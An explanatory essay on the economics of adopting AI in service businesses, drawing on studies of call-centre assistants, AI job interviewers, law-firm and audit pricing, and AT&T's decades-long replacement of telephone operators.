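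One study of an AI assistant covered 5,179 service agents, according to the literature review *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023). Their company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. Agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the most skilled gained little. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that staff turnover also fell.

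A 14% productivity gain would cut the large centre's staff cost from $6 to $5.26 a case, saving $0.74. Fin charges $35 a month per user for such an assistant. An employee who works 1,600 hours a year on cases of eight and a half minutes handles over 900 a month, so the assistant costs about 4 cents a case. If it worked as well as the one in the study, the centre would gain $0.70 a case, compared with $1.20 from automation. An offshore centre with the same case length would gain about $0.21 a case, whereas automation would lose it $1.20. Low wages are therefore a much weaker argument against assisting staff than against replacing them.

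But faster answers aren't necessarily better. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents who handle refunds, returns and delivery problems by chat for Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. Customers start with a chatbot and reach a person if it can't help. Alibaba gave some of these agents, chosen at random, an AI assistant that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution, which the agents could use, change or ignore.

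Agents with the assistant finished chats faster and received higher customer ratings, but customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days. In the formula, the assistant lowered the staff cost per case without clearly reducing mistakes. A manager who looked only at the ratings would have overestimated its benefit.

Agents whose ratings were in the top fifth before the trial did worse with the assistant. Their ratings fell, and more of their customers contacted the centre again. These agents handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant they spent longer away from each one. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a way of working that had suited these agents. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had found smaller gains for skilled staff, but Alibaba's centre would do better not to give its best agents the assistant at all. Alibaba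 built the assistant in 2023, so the trial is better evidence about how people work with suggestions than about what current models can do.

### A trial of AI in place of a person

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested automating a whole step of recruitment, the job interview, with PSG Global Solutions. PSG recruits staff for other companies and belongs to the outsourcing group Teleperformance. It randomly assigned applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

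*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reviews an experiment that compared AI and human job interviewers. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 entered the experiment and 53,660 formed the main comparison. Of the applicants interviewed by AI, 9.73% received offers, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by humans. Among all applicants, the AI group was also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. Among those who accepted an offer, the AI group was 6% more likely to do each.

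Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired, which makes it less likely that the offer rate rose because recruiters were less strict with the AI's applicants. Transcripts show that the AI covered more of the required topics. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that about 60% of PSG's recruiters had predicted worse interviews. Managers who rely on their staff's forecasts may therefore reject an AI system that would have worked.

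Hiring took longer with the AI, a median of 22 days instead of 19, even though it was available at any hour and reached applicants sooner. Recruiters had to review conversations they hadn't taken part in, and the median time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 days to 6.7. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems.

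Jabarian and Henkel also estimated how many interviews a firm must run before AI pays for itself. They assumed a one-off cost of $10,000 and used three wage levels and three AI prices. The wage levels are adjusted estimates, and the lowest represents the Philippines.

| Staff cost per interview | AI at $1.30 | AI at $2.06 | AI at $3.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.48 | 8,475 interviews | 23,810 | Never |
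| $3.50 | 4,545 | 6,944 | 21,277 |
| $6.37 | 1,972 | 2,320 | 2,994 |

Automation pays off sooner where wages are higher, as in the call-centre example, but it can also pay off where wages are low. PSG could recover the $10,000 quickly at the lowest AI price because it runs tens of thousands of interviews. But the estimates leave out any extra time recruiters spend on reviews. In the Philippines, the saving at the lowest AI price is $1.18 an interview, and a few minutes of extra review could use up much of it.

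Jabarian thinks voice AI is currently best suited to conducting large numbers of structured interviews. Other conversations may be harder to automate. Jabarian and Henkel cite a 2025 experiment by James Choi and colleagues in which AI was less effective than people at collecting debts by phone.

### What scale does to the decision

Fixed costs were a much larger obstacle before firms could rent AI agents by the outcome. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated which tasks American firms could profitably automate with computer vision (software that interprets images). They asked people who knew each task how accurate a system would need to be, calculated the cost of building it, and compared that cost with the pay of the workers doing the task.

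Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save roughly $14,000 a year, but they estimated that a typical system would cost $1.765m to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain. Across the economy, only 23% of the pay for vision tasks was for work worth automating at the level of individual firms. Even when they assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share rose only to 49%, because many firms had too little of any one task to make automation worthwhile.

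Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises research that assumed computing costs would fall by 22% a year. The results depended more on engineering, data and the accuracy required than on computing costs, so Brookings expected automation to slow after the first profitable tasks, until costs fell substantially or someone found a new business model.

Some customer service vendors now build one AI agent and rent it to thousands of firms. Each client still has to prepare its own instructions and check the results, but its fixed cost can be far lower. If renting cuts the small centre's fixed cost from $600,000 to $60,000 a year, its spending falls from $4.80 to $2.10 a case, and automation saves money. This removes one of the large incumbent's advantages over a small entrant.

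*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) drops the earlier study's assumption that AI must replace a person on the whole task. In the paper's model, a firm also chooses how accurate its AI should be. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last, so a firm often does best to stop early and leave the difficult part to people. For the large centre, raising *r* from 60% to 70% would save another $600,000 a year, so it is worth doing only if the better system adds less than that to the centre's other costs.

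Li and colleagues find that, for single firms, about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating, mostly through partial automation. The earlier 23% estimate uses a different definition, so the lower figure doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive. When all firms share one system, the percentage rises sharply and AI does most of the work in each task it is used for. Both studies cover only images, so neither percentage applies to call centres or law firms, but sharing a language model spreads its fixed costs across firms in the same way.

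### Whether to wait

A firm that expects AI to get cheaper has no reason to wait if it can rent the AI. It can start saving now and pay the lower price once the price falls. Waiting has value when the firm must first spend money it can't get back, for instance on rebuilding its procedures or on severance pay.

Suppose the large centre must spend $3m once to change over, on top of its yearly costs, but expects better tools to halve the changeover cost within a year. Waiting a year would save $1.5m on the changeover but forgo $1.2m in lower running costs, so, ignoring interest, the centre should wait. If it expected the changeover cost to fall by only a quarter, waiting would save just $750,000, and it should start now.

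Prices may not keep falling. Gartner (2026) predicts that AI will cost more than $3 per resolved query by 2030, which is more than many offshore agents cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, vendors to stop subsidising their customers, and queries to become harder and need more computing. At $3 per resolution, the large centre would still gain 40 cents a case, but a small further increase could eliminate that gain.

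Recent prices, however, suggest that voice AI is getting cheaper. Jabarian and Henkel based their estimates on a vendor charging 8 cents a minute in August 2025, and Enterprise DNA's *Voice AI* reports that OpenAI now offers a voice model at 5 cents a minute. The products differ, and the cost per query could still rise if AI takes on longer and harder conversations. This uncertainty is a reason not to dismiss experienced staff too quickly. Gartner expects new rules on the right to speak to a person to make some firms rehire, possibly at higher pay.

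However, a firm that waits also learns later. Jabarian and Henkel's cost model includes an AI failure rate that falls for two reasons: the vendor improves its system over time, and the firm improves its own conversation scripts as it runs more interviews. Waiting delays only the second improvement. They assume a deliberately high failure rate of 25% at launch and 5% a year later. In the Philippines, at the lowest AI price, this drop would raise the saving per interview from $0.56 to $1.06. But their figures are consistent with almost any split between the two causes, so they don't show whether a firm should start early.

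The split can reverse the large centre's decision. Suppose the centre learns enough from its first million cases to raise *r* from 60% to 70%, which is worth $600,000 a year. If it waits, it loses $1.2m in the first year and another $600,000 in the second, because it has not yet learned from those cases. Waiting then costs $1.8m and saves $1.5m, so the centre should start at once. A rival that started first would also have costs 60 cents a case lower when the two next bid for a contract, and the centre could lose the client.

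But if the improvement comes from the vendor's next model, the rival gets no such lead, because both firms can rent that model. A firm's own records of difficult cases and how it solved them are harder for a rival to buy. The centre can start collecting these records by automating one kind of query first, without committing the full $3m. A trial of 50,000 cases with a 2% error rate would give it about 1,000 mistakes to study.

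## Who keeps the savings, the firm or its clients?

A call centre that saves $1.20 a case with AI may have to pass some or all of the saving on to its clients. How much it keeps depends on how it charges and how hard its clients can bargain.

### The same AI under hourly and fixed pricing

Suppose AI removes 30% of the hours from every job at the example firm and costs $2m a year. A time saving of that size is plausible in some professional work. McKinsey has said its AI tools save its consultants around 30% of their time, according to *Is AI about to kill the billable hour consulting model?* (Kandola, 2026). The firm can charge by the hour or agree fixed prices, and it can keep all 1,000 staff or cut them to 700. The table leaves out severance pay.

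| $m a year | Revenue | Pay | Other costs | AI | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 80 | 50 | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| Hourly pricing, staff kept | 56 | 50 | 18 | 2 | −14 |
| Hourly pricing, staff cut by 30% | 56 | 35 | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| Fixed price held, staff cut by 30% | 80 | 35 | 18 | 2 | 25 |
| Fixed price cut by 20%, staff cut by 30% | 64 | 35 | 18 | 2 | 9 |

Under hourly pricing, the firm sells 480,000 fewer hours at $50 each. Cutting staff saves $31.25 in pay for each of those hours, but the firm still has to pay for its offices and systems. So it loses most of its profit even if it cuts staff immediately, and makes a large loss if it doesn't.

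Under fixed pricing, the firm's profit more than doubles, at least until clients ask for a discount. The firm can cut its price by about 16% and still earn its original $12m profit. With a larger cut, it would earn less than it would have without AI, provided it could have kept its clients at the old price.

The firm could also keep all its staff and look for more work. Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* describes law firms that use the time AI saves to attract and serve more clients. But each job now takes 70% of the hours it used to, so the example firm would need 43% more jobs to keep its staff busy. Under hourly pricing, that would bring revenue back to $80m, and the cost of AI would leave profit at $10m, lower than before.

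Raising the hourly rate is more promising. With 700 staff, the firm earns its old $12m if it charges just under $60 an hour instead of $50. Its clients would pay $67m for work that used to cost $80m, the same 16% discount as under fixed pricing. Both sides care about the price of the whole job, and a firm that bills by the hour can protect that price if clients accept a higher rate.

Kandola, who founded a company that sells software to consultancies, argues that a firm whose delivery time halves loses margin unless it can double its rates. That is true if the firm keeps all its staff. If the example firm halved its staff along with its hours, a rate of about $71 would keep its profit at $12m.

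### What decides the discount

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches clients as lower prices. With 300 fewer staff, the example firm saves $13m a year ($15m in pay, less $2m for AI). If it keeps its fixed prices unchanged, pass-through is zero. If it offers a 20% discount, clients save $16m and pass-through is 123%. If it bills by the hour at its old rate, clients save $24m and pass-through is 185%.

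A firm can keep most of a saving its rivals haven't made, because it only has to match their prices. Once the rivals rent the same AI and cut their own costs, each can cut its prices by 16% and earn as much as before. A client who asks for bids should then get a discount close to 16%.

Fixed-price contracts delay the discount until renewal. If a third of the example firm's fixed-price contracts come up for renewal each year, and every client gets 20% off at renewal, annual profit falls from $25m to about $20m after the first round of renewals, $14m after the second and $9m after the third. The firm is ahead until the last third of its clients renew. Revenue from existing IT outsourcing services is already shrinking in this way, which the industry calls AI deflation.

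Clients also have to know there is a saving before they can ask for a share of it. In a 2025 survey by Everlaw, which sells software for legal work, nearly three-fifths of in-house legal staff didn't know whether their outside law firms used AI (Pasternak, 2026, *New Research*). The firms may think they have been more open than this. In the UK and Ireland, 81% of law firms say they tell clients about their use of AI at least occasionally, but only 7% of clients remember a lawyer telling them unprompted (Clio, *Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain*).

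Finally, a client won't pay the firm much more than it would spend doing the work itself. In the earlier in-house example, a client that needs 10,000 hours a year would save nothing by leaving the firm, so it can't get a discount by threatening to leave. A client that needs 20,000 hours could do the work itself for $35 an hour, so it can demand 30% off. If every client got that discount, the firm's profit would fall to $1m. Large clients can therefore expect more of the savings than small ones.

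### KPMG as a client

One of the clearest cases of a client asking for AI savings is KPMG International, which coordinates the accounting firm's national partnerships. In 2025 it argued that AI was making its audit cheaper and that its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, should pass on the savings, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times as *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings*. KPMG International threatened to find another auditor if the fee didn't fall significantly.

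The audit fee KPMG paid fell 14%, from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025. KPMG would have paid in sterling, so exchange rates affect that percentage.

AI was only one of KPMG's arguments for a discount. KPMG also said that its books weren't especially complicated, and that Grant Thornton should have become quicker after auditing them for several years. Those two arguments could have justified a discount without any AI, and the account of the talks comes from unnamed people. So we can't attribute the whole 14% discount to AI, or tell how much of Grant Thornton's saving it represents.

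KPMG was also an unusually strong client. It knows from its own business how long an audit takes and how AI changes the hours required, and it could credibly threaten to switch auditors. That gave it bargaining power even though it couldn't do the work itself, since a company needs an outside auditor.

Most companies haven't had the same success. Ideagen Audit Analytics, which tracks company disclosures, found that average audit fees had risen in all but one European country in the previous year. Asked about its own case, KPMG International said that developing and running AI can add costs as well as save them, and that AI's greatest effect would probably be on audit quality. The Irish Times notes that KPMG's success could encourage other companies to press their auditors, including KPMG, for lower fees.

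### Are law firms' clients paying less?

Some of the largest buyers of legal services are now making demands like KPMG's. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Citigroup are pressing law firms to show how AI has reduced their bills, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). Citi asks firms that bid for its work to explain their savings from AI. Morgan Stanley is moving much of its outside legal work to competitive bidding and to fees not based on hours. Neither the information Citi gets nor the competition among Morgan Stanley's bidders guarantees a lower bill.

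The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) notes that two reports from October 2026 seem to conflict on whether clients are already getting a share of the savings. The reports come from Clio and Everlaw, which both sell AI software to the legal profession.

Clio's *Legal Trends Report* (2026) combines billing data from tens of thousands of law firms that use its software with surveys of legal professionals and consumers. The average lawyer recorded 28% of the working day as billable in 2016 and 39% in 2025, and Clio projects 42% for 2026. The projected rise would add about a quarter of an hour of billable time to an eight-hour day. Among legal professionals at firms using AI, 64% say it has increased revenue, compared with 36% a year earlier. Firms using Clio's own AI also record 8.1% more revenue per lawyer than comparable firms without it, but better-run firms may be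 quicker to buy AI, so the software may not have caused the whole difference.

For its *In-House Innovation Report* (2026), Everlaw worked with Wakefield Research to survey 300 in-house legal professionals in the United States. Because of AI, 54% say they already send less work to law firms, and another 44% expect to rely on them less within a year. Pasternak reports how much respondents think they have saved through their law firms' use of AI.

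| Savings from outside lawyers' use of AI | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Significant | 13% |
| Moderate | 56% |
| Slight | 23% |
| None | 8% |

This looks like a big change from the year before, when 59% of in-house departments reported no noticeable savings from their law firms' AI, according to Law360's *In-House Teams Increasing GenAI Use, Relying Less On Firms*, though some of the change could come from surveying different people. The 2025 survey covered 657 people in 30 countries.

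The two reports measure different things. Clio measured how much of their day lawyers bill, which can rise even as each job gets cheaper if lawyers take on more jobs. Everlaw asked clients for their impression of their savings, which can be right even if the total bill hasn't fallen. Both the client and the firm could reasonably say that AI had helped them if, for example, it cut the hours on a case by 10% and the firm raised its rate by 9%, as the largest American firms did in 2025. The client would pay about 2% less than last year, and 10% less than the case would have cost at the new rate without AI.

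Little of the savings seems to have reached clients. Heads of in-house legal departments expect larger budgets next year, but not large enough to cover the cost of adopting AI, higher salaries and rising law-firm fees (Law360's *AI Costs Outpace Budget Gains For In-House Legal Teams*).

### Is hourly pricing ending?

In Everlaw's survey, 17% of clients expect most legal work to be priced by outcome within a year, 47% within three years and 81% within five. Nobody chose "never". Some may have counted fixed fees as outcome pricing, since the question contrasted outcome pricing only with hourly billing.

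Lawyers and other legal staff are more cautious about what has happened so far. In a separate survey of more than 250 legal professionals, 19% said AI had already significantly changed billing, up eight percentage points from a year earlier, and another 31% expected it to do so within the next year (Everlaw's *Generative AI Becomes the New Standard for Legal Work* (2026)).

Billing records from smaller American law firms show almost no change. The software company 8am compared the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025 at more than 60,000 law firms, most of them in the United States (Ambrogi, 2026, *Reports of the Billable Hour’s Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds*).

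| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms billing only by the hour | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| Firms billing only flat fees | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| Flat fees as a share of all invoices | 16% | 15% |

The type of work largely explains which firms use flat fees. Flat fees make up 88% of invoices at traffic-law firms and 64% at immigration firms, but under 7% in civil litigation and 3% in family law. A lawyer can predict how long a speeding case will take, but a divorce may settle in a month or go on for years, and hourly pricing protects the firm if the case runs long. AI can shorten both kinds of case without making divorces more predictable, so faster work alone won't necessarily lead firms to abandon hourly billing.

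Under hourly pricing, firms might also keep savings by billing a larger share of the hours they record. In 8am's data, that share rose from 44% to 49% at firms with 11 or more employees, which billed nearly 12% more hours while recording slightly fewer. Suppose a lawyer used to record ten hours on a job and bill 4.4 of them. If AI cuts the work to nine hours and the firm bills 49%, the client still pays for about 4.4 hours and the firm keeps the saving. Ambrogi doesn't attribute the increase to AI, and better record-keeping could also explain it. The example firm couldn't keep savings this way because it already bills every hour it works.

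Larger firms have also done well while charging by the hour. Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) attributes the growth to record increases in billing rates, strong demand and higher productivity. Some lawyers at the hundred largest American firms now charge $2,000 an hour, according to Thomson Reuters' *The $2,000 hour problem*. Nearly every client in Everlaw's survey was sending less work to outside firms or planning to, so either the cuts are small or other work has replaced what the firms lost. Thomson Reuters' *5 critical insights from the 2026 State of the US Legal Market* had told in-house teams that softening demand gave them a rare chance to renegotiate, but demand was strong in the first half of the year.

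The evidence of change is better in Britain and Ireland. Clio reports that fixed or flat fees now cover 53% of legal matters there, and hourly billing 32%. Fixed-fee matters tend to be small and routine, so their share of revenue is probably lower than 53%. Even so, this is far from the American pattern, and it shows that a legal market can work when hourly billing is less common than fixed fees.

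The largest firms also say they are adapting. In Clio's survey, 86% of solo lawyers and 78% of small firms had made no pricing changes in response to AI, compared with 46% of the largest firms. But a pricing change could be a higher hourly rate. Clio argues that small firms have something to lose by not changing their pricing, because a lawyer who bills by the hour and finishes in one hour instead of five has given the client an 80% discount (quoted in Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says*).

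Predictions that the billable hour will end have repeatedly been wrong. Above the Law (2026) notes that a new one appears every few years while firms go on charging more. AI gives clients a stronger case against hourly billing because it is reducing the hours that work takes. But large law firms have little reason to change as long as clients accept higher rates. The forecast that most work will be priced by outcome within a year looks wrong for the United States, and there is little evidence so far on whether it will happen within five years.

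### What the firm takes on with outcome pricing

Under outcome pricing, as under fixed pricing, the firm keeps what it saves by working faster, but it isn't paid for work that fails to achieve the agreed outcome.

A firm that pursues disputed insurance claims for businesses might spend $4,000 on staff time and AI for each claim, win or lose, and charge a fixed $5,000. If a client asks to pay only for claims that succeed, and the firm expects to win 80% of them, it needs to charge $6,250 per success to earn the same $1,000 a claim on average.

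| Actual success rate | Average income per claim | Average profit per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| 70% | $4,375 | $375 |
| 64% | $4,000 | $0 |
| 60% | $3,750 | −$250 |

If the firm has overestimated its success rate by ten percentage points, it loses more than 60% of its profit. A firm moving from hourly billing may never have measured this rate carefully, because its income didn't depend on it.

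A small firm can lose money through bad luck even if its estimate is correct. With ten independent claims and an 80% chance of winning each, the firm has a 12% chance of winning six or fewer and making a loss. With a hundred claims, the chance of a loss is far below 1%. Large firms can therefore carry this risk more easily, as long as the claims don't all fail for the same reason. A court ruling, or an AI system that makes the same mistake in every file, could defeat many claims at once.

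The client also has some control over which claims the firm gets. Suppose half are easy, with a 95% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 65% chance, for an average of 80%. If the client uses AI to handle the easy ones itself, the firm is left with the hard ones and earns only about $63 a claim. If hard claims also take more work, the firm loses money. A contract can prevent this by setting a separate price for each kind of claim or by requiring the client to send all of them.

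A firm that charges by results has to agree with its client on what counts as success. If an insurer offers to pay half a claim, the firm may consider that a success when the client doesn't. The firm also has a reason to accept quickly, since further work costs it money and may earn it nothing more. AI vendors that charge per resolved query have the same problem, because a query may be counted as resolved when the customer has just given up. A client could refuse to pay when a customer returns within three days, but someone would have to track the returns and decide whether the new query is about the same problem.

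Results are even harder to define in consulting. If a consultancy takes a share of the costs it saves a client, the two have to agree on what the client would have spent without it. The client can argue that it would have made some of the savings anyway, and the consultancy can blame disappointing results on managers who ignored its advice. Settling these questions in advance takes time on every contract, which may not be worthwhile for a small job.

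Kandola thinks outcome pricing becomes workable once a consultancy has turned its methods into software, so that reviewing answers from a hundred people takes about as much effort as reviewing one person's. This makes the firm's costs more predictable, but the success rate and the definition of success still have to be settled. Outcome pricing isn't an option in some work. For example, professional rules don't allow an auditor's fee to depend on the audit's findings, because the auditor would then have a financial interest in them.

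The firm and the client can also share the risk. If the claims firm charged $3,000 for every claim and another $2,500 for each success, its revenue would still average $5,000 a claim at an 80% success rate. At 60% it would make a profit of $500 a claim instead of losing $250, and it would break even at 40%. The client would pay $3,000 for each failed claim instead of nothing, and $5,500 for each success instead of $6,250.

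## Why did the American telephone company take ninety years to replace its operators?

A firm that keeps the savings from automation has a strong reason to automate. American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which dominated American telephone service for most of the twentieth century, kept those savings, and its local prices often went up when it replaced a city's operators with machines. Yet it didn't finish replacing its operators until 1978.

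| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invents a mechanical switch |
| Early 1900s | AT&T tests automatic equipment and finds no material savings |
| 1917 | AT&T begins advising its regional companies to automate in large cities |
| 1919 | AT&T's first dial telephones start work in Norfolk, Virginia |
| 1930 | 32% of AT&T's telephones have dial service |
| 1940 | 60% have it |
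| 1978 | The last manual exchange closes, on Santa Catalina Island in California |

According to the economists Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, AT&T took thirty years to start replacing its operators partly because so much of its business depended on how they connected calls. The replacement then took another sixty years, they argue, because the machines saved far less in small towns than in large cities.

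### What depended on the operators

Before dial telephones, a caller told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she plugged a wire into a switchboard to make the connection. In a large exchange she usually passed the call to a second operator, who rang the other person. The first operator also timed the call and wrote the billing ticket. Operators made up more than half of AT&T's workforce.

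A machine could connect a call but couldn't understand speech. In large cities a telephone number was the name of an exchange followed by four digits, and a dial could send only digits. AT&T eventually solved this by assigning letters to the numbers on the dial, so that callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name. Customers then needed new telephones, numbers and directories, and lessons in dialling, which the company gave in person and through newspapers, radio and cinemas. Some resented having to do the operator's work.

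AT&T also had to find new ways to monitor calls and handle emergencies, and some exchanges needed new buildings. Replacing wages with equipment changed the company's accounts, and it needed a regulator's approval to change its prices. Preparing an exchange took years, although the final change of wires took a few minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday.

Another possible explanation is that operators' jobs included tasks the machines couldn't do. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this was the main obstacle, because AT&T gave those tasks to other staff when it automated. They think the links between switching and the rest of the business mattered more.

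Those links can't account for all of the first thirty years, because the machines didn't match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. A few independent telephone companies still found Strowger's system useful before then, especially in rural exchanges that struggled to staff a switchboard around the clock. The study doesn't separate the years AT&T spent waiting for better machines from the years it spent working out how to use them.

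### Why a firm might automate everything or nothing

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how links between tasks can block automation. A firm carries out several activities, such as billing and customer help. Each activity combines a task of its own with one that all the activities share. At AT&T, the shared task was connecting calls. A machine makes any task cheaper, but an activity also costs less when both its tasks use the same method.

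Suppose a firm has five activities. Automating a task saves $1 per unit sold in each activity that uses it, and a mismatch between manual and automatic methods costs $1.50 per activity.

| Tasks automated | Saved by machines | Lost through mismatch | Change in cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common task only | $5.00 | $7.50 | +$2.50 |
| All six tasks | $10.00 | $0 | −$10.00 |

Automating only the common task would raise the firm's costs even if the machine were free. This happens whenever a mismatch costs more than a machine saves on one task. Automating everything saves $10 a unit but requires six investments. If each investment costs $2m a year, the firm should automate everything if it sells more than 1.2 million units a year and otherwise automate nothing.

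Better machines or a growing market can therefore lead a firm that has resisted all automation to change all its tasks at once. But the model assumes that mismatches are costly, and measuring that cost requires evidence from actual firms.

### What changed along with the switchboard

Feigenbaum and Gross went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages and a list from AT&T's archives to identify 688 cities that had begun changing to dial service by April 1940. They used census records to see how the local telephone workforce changed. They concentrated on cities of up to 100,000 people, which usually changed over all at once, and compared them with cities that still had manual service.

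After a changeover, the number of women working as operators fell by more than a third. Telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics, managers and electrical engineers, but fewer electricians. The operators who remained were 1.6 years older on average, probably because long-distance and emergency calls needed more experience than local ones. The number of workers per manager fell by about 13, a large change given a sample average of 22.

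These figures show that AT&T reorganised its work, but they are weaker evidence that reorganising caused the delay. Any company that installs machines needs people to maintain them. One supervisor could also watch a whole row of operators, so removing operators would lower the number of workers per manager anyway. AT&T's records are better evidence, because they describe the problems its engineers had to solve before dial service could work.

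### Why large cities came first

Each new subscriber can call every existing one, so a network of *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections. With 1,000 subscribers that is about 500,000, and with 45,000 it is more than a billion. In large cities, calls passed through more operators, and each operator had more of the switchboard to learn.

Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises with the number of possible connections. A city with ten times as many subscribers as a town would then save about a hundred times as much by automating. As the machines improved, automation became worthwhile in smaller places, but a town needed much better machines than a city did. The order in which cities automated fits this explanation.

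| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with at least some dial service by 1940 |
|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others in the sample | 7% |

Cities where more young women already had jobs were no more likely to automate, even though AT&T had complained of a shortage of suitable operators. The Depression and the Second World War slowed installation, but not for long enough to explain a delay of decades. Many Americans lived in places where the machines saved little. In 1940, 43.5% of the population was rural, and the island where the last manual exchange closed had about 2,000 people.

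The assumption about costs is probably too strong, because most possible connections never carry a call. Across the industry, employees per million calls fell from 15.5 in 1902 to 12.0 in 1917, before AT&T had any dial telephones, even though the number of calls quadrupled. National averages could hide rising costs in the largest cities. But large cities would also have automated first if the machines simply had high fixed costs, as in the earlier comparison of large and small call centres.

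### Which theory of delay fits?

Cannibalisation explains little of AT&T's delay. A customer who dialled a call was still AT&T's customer, so replacing operators didn't reduce the company's sales. After a settlement with the Justice Department in 1913, AT&T was effectively a regulated monopoly, and most customers couldn't switch to another company.

AT&T had faced competition earlier, when thousands of independent companies entered the market after the original telephone patents expired in 1894. By 1907 its market share was down to 51%. This competition wasn't enough to make AT&T adopt machines that had performed no better than operators in its own tests. The replacement effect could have weakened its incentive to innovate, but that can't explain why the early machines performed badly.

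Henderson and Clark's theory, in which a firm's knowledge suits only its old method, fits better. But they focused on firms that don't notice their knowledge is out of date, whereas AT&T knew the limits of manual switching in the 1900s and tested automatic systems almost continuously from 1907. AT&T struggled to work out dozens of connected changes.

Local managers may have added to the delay. AT&T's regional companies decided when to automate each exchange, and headquarters had to persuade managers who doubted that the machines would be reliable or save money. A second study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), points out that Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar city ten miles away, waited until 1939. It attributes some of these differences in timing to chance, and nothing in the example suggests that Lowell's managers were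 protecting their own jobs.

A more serious objection to the case as a whole is that regulators limited AT&T's return on its capital, which could have reduced its incentive to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that in practice the rules encouraged automation, because the company could use spending on equipment to justify higher prices. Newspapers reported price rises "because of added expense of the dial system".

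Britain and Australia had different rules and were just as slow. Both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain kept some manual exchanges until 1976 and Australia until 1991. This makes American regulation an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out a lack of competition, since state postal services ran the telephones in both countries. Feigenbaum and Gross think competition would probably have slowed automation by dividing customers among several networks, each with less volume to cover the cost. They base this partly on a study of cement plants, and acknowledge that they have no competitive American network for comparison.

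### What happened to the operators

The second study follows the operators themselves. Historians can't easily trace women from one census to the next, because many changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross linked about 27,000 operators to the census taken ten years later by using family trees on the genealogy site FamilySearch, where relatives had attached the census records. They compared operators in cities that had changed to dial with operators elsewhere, and with other working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

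Operators whose city changed over were eight percentage points less likely to be telephone-company operators ten years later, a fall of about a third. Those over 25 were also about seven points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain.

Few of the displaced operators found other jobs in the telephone industry or on private switchboards. Among those who still worked, about 10% ended up in a lower-paid occupation because of the change. On average, their occupations paid about 5% less than those of operators in cities that had kept manual service. The census didn't record individual pay before 1940, so this figure is based on the typical pay of each occupation and misses any wage cuts within an occupation.

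In a government survey of 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities, 18 were working for the telephone company again a year later and 33 had jobs in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

Women who reached working age after the changeover did better. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80%, but the share of young women with jobs barely changed. These figures cover white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T mainly hired from. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work and typing by 0.5. The youngest tended to take the restaurant jobs, which paid less.

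Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as a sign that employers found new uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. Wages for young women didn't clearly fall, though the data can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction. The employment estimate is also imprecise, and a test at the 10% significance level narrowly fails to rule out a loss as large as the number of operator jobs that disappeared.

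The recovery also depended on other jobs being available. In the cities hit hardest by the early years of the Depression, employment among young women did fall after a changeover.

### How much of the delay carries over to AI?

A service firm that adopts AI can rent the model, and its clients can go on writing and speaking as they always have, whereas the telephone company had to build exchanges and give its customers new telephones. A call centre's cost per query also doesn't rise because it has more customers, so small firms have less reason to wait than small towns did.

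Firms may still need to change the work around the AI. In a 2023 revision of their first study, Feigenbaum and Gross suggested that links between tasks might help explain why AI hadn't yet automated much work. They cite a distinction between AI that fits into an existing process, such as detecting card fraud, and AI that needs a new process built around it. Answering questions about order status is close to the first kind. Drafting contracts is harder to separate from the rest of a law firm's work, because training, review and billing all depend on it.

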